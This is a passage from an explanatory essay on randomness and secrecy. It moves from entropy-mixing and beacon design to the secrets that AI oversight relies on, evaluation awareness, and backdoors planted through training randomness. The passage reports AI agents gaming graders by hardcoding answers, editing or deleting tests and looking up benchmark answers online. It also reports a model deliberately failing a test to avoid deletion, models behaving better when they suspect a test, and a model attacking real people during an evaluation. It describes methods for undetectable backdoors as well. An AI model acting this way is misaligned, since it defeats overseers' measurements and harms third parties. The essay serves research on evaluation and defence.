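Bernstein replied that anyone who can read the generator's state can usually also read the long-term keys, so "dribbling fresh entropy" into the generator comes too late. Ts'o also doubted that recovery was a high priority, although Bernstein's design would do poorly at it. Arnold Reinhold, another participant, answered that replacing keys regularly can limit the damage if they are stolen, but a generator seeded only once never recovers.

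Brown found some tension in Bernstein's position. A device that knows x and y has effectively copied the generator's state, so anyone who worries about such a device should also worry about stolen states. That seems right, but fresh entropy helps a generator recover from a stolen state only after the spying stops. A malicious device that remains in the computer can see the new entropy too, and perhaps choose some of it.

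Virtual machines provide a clearer case for fresh input. If someone copies a running machine and starts both copies, both generate the same "random" numbers. Linux used to correct this only when it next reseeded, which could take up to five minutes. According to Donenfeld, it can now mix in a unique identifier within microseconds of being notified that it has been copied. A generator that never took new input would keep producing the same numbers as the other copy.

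### Which replies answer the objection?

Several people pointed out that the computation the attack needs grows quickly. Ts'o (2014), in *Entropy Attacks!*, a cryptography mailing list thread, calculated that cutting a 256-bit key to an effective 128 bits would take 2^128 tries. The device does as much extra work as it saves the attacker, so the attack only moves part of a brute-force search onto the victim's processor. His calculation limits the objection but doesn't answer it, because the attacks on nonces and the hidden channel need only a few bits at a time. Donenfeld later stated that hashing in the processor's numbers "never hurts", because a backdoor would have to find an input that gives a chosen hash. This doesn't fully answer the objection either, because finding an input that gives four chosen bits of a hash is feasible, even though matching an entire hash is not.

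Kelsey gave a better reply, suggesting that a system take 256 bits from Intel's generator first and then collect entropy from everything else. The chip would have to contribute before the other inputs existed. This answers the objection if at least one later source is unpredictable to the chip and the last source isn't malicious. Bernstein's post had already recommended reading the more trustworthy sources last. The order is easier to control when a system seeds itself once. Kelsey's earlier proposal for Linux, which mixed in new bits from the chip at every request, would have put the chip last each time.

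Reinhold (2014) proposed making the hash slow and timing the last source. Intel's generator normally responds almost at once. If each hash took five milliseconds, a dishonest generator that tried 16 values would take about 80 milliseconds longer, and the system could reject its output because of the delay. This works only if the clock can be trusted, and Reinhold conceded that a malicious processor might stop its own timers.

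A slow hash also takes time that a device could use to collect entropy. Kelsey (2014) imagined a device that collects eight bits a second and needs a key ten seconds after it starts. If it collects entropy throughout, it gets 80 bits. If it spends the last five seconds hashing, it collects only 40, and the slow hash adds the equivalent of perhaps 25 more by making each guess take more computation, for a total of about 65. The precaution would therefore weaken the keys of devices that already have trouble making good ones.

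Kelsey's broader reply was that an attacker whose code can read all the generator's inputs has "pretty much won", since that code could leak the keys by some other hidden route. Ts'o thought a malicious generator was plausible because the generator is a separate part of the chip. He thought a processor that spied on memory would require 10 to 100 times as many engineers to know about it, and any of them might make it public. ianG, another participant, was less confident in whistleblowers, and estimated that about ten had emerged from around a million Americans with top-secret clearances.

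These arguments are good reasons to worry about other attacks first, but they don't show that adding a source is harmless. The dishonest source might be a USB device that picks up the other inputs through electrical or timing leaks without controlling the processor. Even a dishonest processor has to get the data it collects out of the computer, and a steady supply of new random numbers gives it a convenient way to do that. Seeding only once removes most of that opportunity.

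### Agreeing on a number with people you don't trust

People who distrust one another face the same problem when they make a random number together. Suppose three people each send a number from 0 to 99, and the result is the last two digits of the total. If they all send at the same moment, one honest random choice is enough to make the result fair. But if the first two send 37 and 85, and the third sees both numbers before replying, they can send 28 to make the result 50. Hashing the numbers together instead of adding them would force the third person to use trial and error, but they would still have some influence over the result.

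No fixed mixing function can remove this influence completely. *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences of contributions in which each dishonest one can depend on everything before it. Earlier researchers had proved that such a sequence can't in general yield a perfectly uniform random number, even if 99% of the contributions are honest. It can yield a number with most of its possible min-entropy when 51% are honest, but not when only half are. These results assume that the dishonest participants have unlimited computing power and that nobody knows which participants they are.

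A classic way to stop people from reacting to one another's numbers is a commitment, a published value that fixes a choice without revealing it. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, in *SoK*, a survey of these protocols, describe two steps:

1. Each person picks a secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. Once all the hashes are public, everyone discloses their number. The others check it against its hash, then combine all the numbers.

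Nobody can change a number after seeing the others, because it would no longer match its hash. The secret numbers must come from a very large range. With only 100 possibilities, anyone could hash all of them and find out what the others had chosen.

The last person to disclose still has an advantage. By then they know everyone else's number, so they can calculate the result and refuse to disclose if they don't like it. The others can't tell a refusal from a lost connection. Suppose Alice and Bob use the protocol to toss a coin, and agree to start again once if someone drops out. If Bob discloses last and wants heads, he can drop out whenever the first result would be tails, which raises his chance of getting heads from 1/2 to 3/4.

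Ethereum, a large public blockchain, has this weakness in the random number used to choose who adds future blocks of transactions. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots and assigns each slot to a participant, who contributes to the number by publishing a block. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains that someone who controls the last k slots of an epoch can choose among 2^k results by choosing which of those blocks to withhold, and *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) uses the same count. Someone who controls 10% of the participants would control the last two slots about 1% of the time, and could then choose among four results.

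### Taking away the last move

One solution is to make the result slow to calculate. Participants publish their numbers during a fixed period, and someone then runs the combined numbers through a verifiable delay function. The function takes a set number of steps that extra computers can't speed up, but anyone can check the answer quickly. If the calculation lasts longer than the contribution period, nobody can learn in time how their own number would affect the result. Choi and colleagues note that this method needs no commitments and works with just one honest participant. The delay has to allow for attackers with faster hardware. If the contribution period is five minutes and an attacker's processor is ten times as fast as the honest one, the calculation must take more than 50 minutes on the honest machine.

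Another approach uses commitments that other people can force open with a slow calculation, so a missing number only delays the result. There is no delay if everyone cooperates, but someone who refuses to disclose their number can learn the result before the others.

The League of Entropy, which runs a public random number service called drand, uses signatures that require contributions from a minimum number of members. Once that many contribute, the result is fixed, so no single member can change or block it, according to *Random Beacons*. The members have to trust that not too many of them will collude.

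Some designs take the final input from someone other than the participants. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes a lottery that adds the hash of a block that doesn't yet exist when players have to disclose. Players can no longer calculate the result before deciding whether to disclose, but whoever produces the block might be able to, and could discard a block if they dislike the result. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) instead randomises the order of disclosure, which makes it harder for a participant to arrange to go last.

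### Public randomness beacons

People can also use a number from someone outside the group. A randomness beacon publishes new random numbers at regular intervals, an idea that the computer scientist Michael Rabin first formalised. These numbers can't serve as keys because everyone can read them, but they are useful because everyone gets the same ones and nobody should know them in advance.

NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. The beacon numbers, dates and signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so NIST can't secretly rewrite the record. Each entry combines the output of at least two generators, according to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*.

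None of this proves that the operator couldn't predict the numbers. Choi and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could produce them by encrypting a counter with a secret key, as a rigged chip could.

Financial markets offer a source that no single operator controls. In *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness*, Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues (2026) collected one bit from each rise or fall in the prices of 11 cryptocurrencies on the Binance exchange. Every five-minute period in 2025 passed their threshold of 512 bits, but about 20% would have failed with Bitcoin alone. They measured Shannon entropy, which can show that a period has too little min-entropy but can't guarantee that it has enough. Their design also needs a delay function, because a trader could otherwise choose the final trades to suit the result.

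A user can also combine two beacons so that only one needs to be honest. In *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a NIST draft (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), each beacon publishes a commitment to a random value that it will disclose a minute later. The user collects both commitments within 45 seconds, before either value is public. When the values appear, the user checks them against the commitments and hashes them together with the rest of the data. A dishonest beacon can't change its value after seeing the other one, but it can fail to publish, and the user then has to abandon the attempt.

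The person using the beacon can also cheat, by trying the numbers from many minutes and reporting the most convenient one. Kelsey and colleagues therefore tell users to publish in advance which beacon and minute they will use, how they will turn the number into a decision, and what they will do if the number never appears. For users who don't announce a time beforehand, the default is noon in Coordinated Universal Time, preferably on the first of the month.

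## Which parts of AI oversight depend on secrets, and are those secrets being kept?

A randomness beacon has to keep each number secret for about a minute before publishing it. People who check AI systems need to keep some secrets for months or years, from systems that have learned from much of the internet and can often search it, run code and open files. Most of these secrets are facts that someone has decided not to disclose, such as the answers to a test or its existence, and few are cryptographic keys.

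Five oversight mechanisms depend on secrets in different ways. The "supervised system" is the AI system that people want to test, monitor or limit.

| Mechanism | What is secret | From whom | What exposure costs | Can someone replace the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests | The questions and answers | The supervised system, and anyone who might publish them or train a model on them | Scores reflect recall or copying as well as ability | Yes, but experts have to write new questions, and old and new scores are hard to compare |
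| Hidden grading code | How the grader decides what passes | The supervised system | The system may score well without doing the task | Partly, because a rewritten grader may have the same gaps |
| Unannounced tests | Whether the current task is a test | The supervised system | Good behaviour may be limited to tests | Only with difficulty, because new tests often resemble old ones |
| Audit sampling | Which items a reviewer will check | The supervised system, until it has finished the work | Faults can go where nobody will look | Yes, with a new draw each time |
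| Watermarking | The key that sets a hidden pattern in a model's text | Anyone who might remove or forge the pattern | The pattern no longer shows where a text came from | Yes for new text, but old text keeps the old pattern |

Other safety methods, such as robustness certificates built on random noise, use random numbers, but their main purpose is not to hide a fact from the system.

### Answers and grading code

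A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually with an automatic grader. Its scores are useful only if a model has to work out the answers. A leak of the answers is hard to detect from the scores alone, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model solved the problem or found the solution, much as a random string looks the same whether or not somebody else has a copy.

A late-2025 NIST overview describes several leaks. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found some models looking up benchmark answers online during testing. Many of those benchmarks were on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and data, and blocking access to it lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Users of SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI agents on fixing bugs in real software, found agents searching a project's history for information about later versions of the code.

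The answers in these cases were hardly secrets, since they were on a public website or in files that came with the task. The benchmarks worked only as long as models didn't look for them. That was a reasonable assumption when models could only answer questions, but not once they could search the web and read files, even though nobody had changed the benchmarks.

Evaluators can keep their questions private, but they have to show a model each question to get an answer. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the questions are only as secret as the developer's records. Private questions therefore tend to become less secret with use, unlike a cryptographic key.

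Grading code may contain no answers, only rules for deciding what passes. Any gap between those rules and what the evaluator wanted lets a model score without doing the task. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a grader should still work after the model has read every line of it, but evaluators can't always count on that. NIST cites researchers who saw models try to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, often successfully. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

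NIST counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule and nothing available to it indicated that the solution was unintended. This is a harsh standard for judging a model, but it is sensible for measurement, because a score obtained through a loophole doesn't measure the skill being tested and puts models that did the task as intended at a disadvantage.

Evaluators can also measure cheating without a secret answer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve legitimately, so any pass was a sign of cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

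### What hidden tests still catch

If an agent can see the tests its program has to pass, it can write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. An obvious remedy is to hide some of the tests from the agent.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested how well this works by giving coding agents 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, an agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a script for running the tests and most of the test cases, all of which it could read and edit. A random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, were held back without the agents being told. A program that had only memorised the visible answers would probably fail the hidden tests.

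Three commercial agents from 2025 (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) together produced 435 solutions to the 145 problems with clear instructions. Nine of these passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden one. Two of the nine were outright reward hacking. Three were shortcuts, such as solving small cases properly and printing a fixed answer for the rest. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test.

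The hidden tests missed another four. Claude Code wrote three programs whose shortcuts also worked on the hidden cases, because the test cases for that problem were poorly distributed. Gemini CLI modified a test file in the fourth case, and its solution passed the hidden tests as well. So nine programs got through the visible tests by hacking or shortcuts, and the hidden tests caught five of them. (This leaves out five cases in which Gemini CLI deleted test files after passing, probably to tidy up.)

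None of the missed shortcuts involved a leak. The agents didn't know there were hidden tests, and some of their shortcuts passed those tests anyway. A hidden test is only useful if it differs enough from the public ones, and keeping it secret doesn't ensure that.

A language model that read each finished program and judged whether it was a real solution did better. Gabor and colleagues found this judge highly effective on the clear problems, where the hidden tests added very little. In a later comparison of seven models, they dropped the hidden tests and used one judge and a check for edited test files. The judge's advantage doesn't depend on secrecy, because a shortcut is usually visible in the code. But the numbers are small, and the researchers reviewed only 27 suspicious cases by hand, so all of their methods may have missed other cheating.

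The remaining nine problems had faulty tests. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but when the input was 1, the grader accepted only a pair beginning with 20250126, although any positive integer would have worked. Agents could hardly pass such tests legitimately, and they wrote the expected answers into their programs far more often than on the 145 clear problems. Codex did this on four of the nine faulty problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two, compared with one, three and none of the clear ones. Mistakes like this may be less likely to be noticed and reported when a test is private, because fewer people read it.

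### Reviewing one item in twenty

A company that uses AI agents may have far more of their work than people can check, which is the usual reason for audit sampling. Suppose a reviewer checks each item with a probability of 5%, and an agent has made the same kind of mistake in 20 items. Each faulty item escapes review with a probability of 0.95. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the reviewer sees at least one with probability

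1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

That is a good result for so little work. The chance rises to 95% with 59 faulty items, or if the reviewer checks 14% of the work instead of 5%. At the 5% rate, a single fault still has a 95% chance of being missed, so sampling is much better at finding repeated faults than at preventing one disaster.

The 64% chance of catching at least one fault holds only if the agent can't predict which items the reviewer will check. An agent that knew which ones could put all 20 faults in the other 95% of the work, and the chance would fall to zero.

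Partial predictability also does damage. Suppose the reviewer dislikes long reports and checks 1% of them, but makes up for it by checking 9% of the short ones. If half the reports are long, the overall rate is still 5%. But if all 20 faults are in long reports, the chance of finding one is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

This could happen without any scheming, since agents may simply make more mistakes in long reports. A uniform random choice protects against both possibilities, so it is worth having even if nobody suspects the agent.

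The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If the reviewer spots only half of them, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 faults drops from 64% to about 40%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a real example. Anthropic checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Its researchers drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from such tests, covering several versions of the model, and had an earlier model grade each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or anything odd. A researcher then read the grader's responses for any transcript it had scored as suspicious and found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

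If 0.3% of the transcripts had contained explicit sandbagging, a sample of that size would have included at least one case about 95% of the time. If only one in 10,000 had contained it, the chance would have been under 10%. So the result is good evidence against common, obvious sandbagging, provided the grader could recognise it. The grader's ability matters more here than the sampling, because the researchers chose from transcripts that already existed and the model couldn't adapt to their choice. Anthropic warns that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected if the model never wrote down what it was doing.

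### Watermark keys

A text watermark relies on a secret in the ordinary cryptographic sense. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software then draws one. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words select half of the vocabulary, and the software makes words from that half slightly more likely to be drawn. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary text of 400 words should contain about 200, give or take 10 or so, and 250 would be very unlikely by chance.

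A developer can easily replace a leaked watermarking key, but text already in circulation keeps the old pattern. The developer must then either stop checking for the old key and lose the ability to recognise that text, or keep checking and risk accepting forgeries. The theft of a key also leaves no trace in the text, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept its key safe.

### Can a model tell a test from real work?

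Some tests depend on the model not recognising them. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that someone is testing it. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes the effects of this awareness on two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding security flaws, and a model that recognises one may underperform. It may behave better than usual if it recognises a propensity test, which measures what it tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down.

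O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test and found a note threatening to delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. This shows that a model can underperform on purpose, though the note gave it an unusually direct reason to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its staff simulated work inside an AI company to see whether the model would sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. Anthropic published AISI's results, which include three measures of evaluation awareness:

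| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests least but was best at recognising them, so anyone who counted only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that the secret was becoming safer.

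O'Brien's report states that the model "correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time", but it was choosing between two conversations, so guessing would have been right half the time. Before the model reads the conversations, there is 1 bit of min-entropy about which one is the test. A success rate of 80% leaves −log2(0.8), or about 0.32 bits. The corresponding figures are 0.47 bits for Opus 4.5 and 0.69 for Sonnet 4.5, so all three models did better than guessing, but none identified the test every time.

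The 45.5% needs to be compared with the share of real conversations that the model wrongly called tests, because a model that called everything a test would recognise every test without being able to tell tests from real conversations.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received early versions of the same model in late January 2026. Its preliminary testing found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take too long, so it gave no formal assessment. Its experience looks very different from AISI's 2.3%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario as well as the model. Apollo's experience also shows that exposure is a problem even if the model's behaviour never changes, because evaluators no longer know how to interpret that behaviour.

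In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covered more recent models and found that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind it, adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

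This figure and the 2.3% for Opus 4.6 come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't show that evaluation awareness rose fortyfold in ten months. The 96% is how often the model considered, in one test, whether the task was a test, which isn't the same as concluding that it was. The figure also doesn't show how often the model has the same thought during real work. If that rate is also 96%, the thought doesn't help the model tell tests from real work, but if it is 5%, the secret of which tasks are tests is nearly gone.

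Anthropic's own audits produced a lower figure for the same model, using a stricter definition. According to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator used tools that interpret the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the activity linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This rise is steadier than the headline figures suggest, and probably more informative, because it compares models on the same scale.

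### Does suspecting a test change what a model does?

Even the 43% figure doesn't measure whether the model's choices became better or worse. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. If a model did this, its test results would be just as reliable even if it recognised every test.

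To measure the effect, researchers have to change the model's suspicion that it is being tested and keep everything else the same. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.6 by recording the model's internal activity in response to pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary situation. Subtracting one recording from the other gave a pattern associated with being tested. The researchers then ran the model on evaluations while suppressing that pattern. As a control, they suppressed unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

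They tried four test-related patterns, and one had a clear effect. When they suppressed it, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by complying with harmful user requests or harmful standing instructions. It still misbehaved less than an unaltered Sonnet 4.5. In scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Scores on a set of biology questions didn't change significantly, so there was no sign of sandbagging on those.

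Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or wondering about a test may be part of how it recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would also wonder in real life and the tests would be accurate. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The near-zero results are encouraging, but the method didn't fully hide the test from the model. In the blackmail scenario, the method removed nearly all of the model's written remarks about being tested, but signs of recognition were still fairly common in its internal activity.

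A simpler experiment is to tell the model outright that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but a drop from 34% to 7% is hard to dismiss. It should worry evaluators, because a test that included the line would have made Fable 5.2 look much better behaved than it was without it.

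OpenAI's results suggest something different. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation did. Naming the right purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one.

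The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated a test's purpose. For example, a model may mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning. If such mistakes explain the gaps, hiding what the tests measured mattered more than hiding that they were tests, and it made the models look worse than they were.

This may also reduce the conflict with the Fable 5.2 result. peralice added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which is a fairly strong hint about the purpose. The two studies also used different models, so the hint may not be the whole explanation.

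A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test, with worse consequences. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, one that targets people through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

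Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model thought nobody real was involved. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model has recognised the test, since it may not continue outside the test.

Experts disagree about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, found this disagreement in interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations. The report concluded that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems but rely on properties that may not last, including models' limited ability to game evaluations.

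## What happens when machine learning takes its randomness on trust?

Most oversight starts with a finished model, after training has already used a great many random numbers. Developers generally take these from a software library without checking them. This creates a danger from people, not from the AI system itself. An outsider who can predict the numbers, or a supplier who can alter them, may be able to undermine a safeguard without touching the training data or the rest of the code.

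### Where the random numbers go

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights, because identical ones would all learn the same thing. The software then feeds the network training examples in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the weights after each batch. It may also crop images at random, or switch off random parts of the network so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one part.

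Prabhu and colleagues list attacks on most of these steps. An attacker who controls the starting weights can slow training or make the model less accurate, and one who decides which parts to switch off can make it worse at recognising a chosen class. Changing only the order of the examples can ruin a model. In one experiment in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), this reduced accuracy to about 11%, 80 percentage points below normal. Nobody would deploy a model that bad, so a careful attacker would aim for something less obvious. Prabhu and colleagues note that reordering can also plant a backdoor.

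Random numbers also protect personal data. A method called differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics, or to the updates that train a model, so that the result reveals little about any one person. Suppose seven people in a village have a rare illness. A health office adds a random 3 to the count and publishes 10. Readers can't tell how much of the 10 is noise, but anyone who can reproduce the random number generator's output can subtract the 3.

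*Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020) points out that the adversary in ordinary encryption is an eavesdropper, but with differential privacy it may be anyone who reads the statistics. Garfinkel and Leclerc, who worked at the US Census Bureau, estimated that protecting the 2020 census would take about 90 terabytes of random data. The bureau planned to seed its generator from both Intel's RDSEED instruction and the operating system, partly because outside reviewers were uneasy about trusting hardware alone. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) reports that the team releasing those birth records had to replace an insecure generator from the standard C library in the software it was using.

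### A certificate made of noise

Random noise can also measure how easily someone could fool a model. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Randomised smoothing limits this problem by making thousands of copies of an image, adding random noise to each, classifying them all and reporting the most common answer.

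Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image smaller than a certain radius can alter that answer. The radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If there are only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to

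R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.25 and 90% of copies agreeing, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. With 99% agreement, R is about 0.58. An attacker limited to a radius of 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

Software can't calculate p_A exactly, so it uses a cautious estimate from the noisy copies. The result is valid only if the noise follows the bell curve. If someone makes the noise gentler than it should be and agreement rises from 90% to 99%, the certified radius almost doubles, although the classifier is no more robust.

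### One bit in 64

Dahiya and colleagues tried this with the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. They compared certificates for 500 small photographs before and after altering the generator. The strongest alteration changed at most one bit in every 64 and overstated the radius by a factor of up to 81.

The 81-fold maximum is less serious than it sounds, because the image had almost no robustness to begin with. With their settings, the method can't certify a radius above about 0.8, so the image must have started with a radius of about 0.01 or less. The share of images affected is more informative. Among those that got the same answer before and after the change, 28% had their radius overstated by more than half. An error that large matters, because Cohen and colleagues found an adversarial example 17% of the time when they searched up to one and a half times the correct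 radius, and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

NIST's tests can detect the change when given enough bits, which partly qualifies Dahiya and colleagues' claim that it is extremely hard to detect and that the tests miss it with their default settings. The 81-fold version failed several of the tests on sequences of a million bits. Of two subtler versions, one overstated the radius by up to 18 times, and by more than half for 9% of images. The other overstated it by up to 6 times, and by more than half for 7%. The three tests that best detected these two versions accept sequences as short as 100 bits, but pass rates fell clearly only above 100,000 bits, so a developer who used the minimum length would have missed both. Testing a million bits would have caught them. The 6-fold version also passed a standard check on whether 5,000 values followed the bell curve.

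Even a cryptographically secure generator wouldn't fully solve this problem. Cryptographers mainly want numbers that nobody can predict, but smoothing also needs them to have the right distribution. Software has to convert the generator's raw bits into bell-curve noise, and someone can tamper with that conversion too. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want official tests to examine the noise itself, with samples of around 100,000 values.

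### A backdoor in the starting weights

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company could build in a backdoor, then charge applicants for small changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that make the model approve the loan. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for certain learning methods the company could do this by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. It could use the data and training procedure the bank asked for and hand over every weight, and the bank would still have no feasible way to tell the model from one trained honestly.

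The main theorem covers random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are drawn from a bell curve and never change. Training adjusts only the final weights, which combine that layer's outputs. In the backdoored version, the fixed weights come from a different distribution that contains a secret pattern but looks like the bell curve to anyone without the key. Adding the key to an input reverses the model's decision. As with Dual EC, whoever chose the numbers knows something about them that nobody else can feasibly work out.

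The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a related result for a second type of one-layer network, assuming that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a large random network of connections.

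The theorem doesn't cover most modern networks, which have many layers and train all of them, and the researchers left open whether this backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on other inputs. The key may also give its owner less of an advantage than Goldwasser and colleagues argued. They held that the backdoor needs much smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the lattice-based version, someone without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

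### Closer to real models

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor for networks with many layers that does give its owner an advantage. The first layer must be random, fixed and smaller than the input, and the later layers must not distort distances too much. Backdoored training differs from honest training only in the randomness of the first layer. The resulting models are so close statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart.

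This backdoor instead lets the owner change an input a lot while barely changing the output, which could produce false matches or hide something from a detection system. In small experiments on a single layer, the owner's altered inputs gave outputs hundreds of millions of times closer to the original outputs than those found by three search methods without the key. The proof of undetectability does not cover a backdoor that strong, though the researchers think detecting it may still be infeasible in practice.

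*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) turns the theoretical 2022 backdoor into working code, using ordinary Python libraries. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, against 68.4% for a clean one. The real key reversed 87% of the backdoored model's decisions, and more than 99% after an adjustment, while a random key reversed about half. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored and clean models.

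This shows that planting the backdoor takes no special cryptographic software, but it is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The models had at most 128 inputs, a size the researchers chose for convenience, and nobody has shown that the underlying problem is hard at that size. The researchers also compared two clean models and found no difference, which suggests that the tests don't raise false alarms but doesn't show that they could have caught a real backdoor. They didn't try further training or a detector that chooses each question based on the last answer, and they didn't check whether repeated use of one key would show up in a log of inputs.

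Other researchers have extended the idea beyond random weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of trained image classifiers, including modern designs. Their proof of undetectability compares the altered model with copies of the original that carry harmless random noise, and it assumes that a standard statistical problem is hard. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

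### Removing a backdoor that nobody can find

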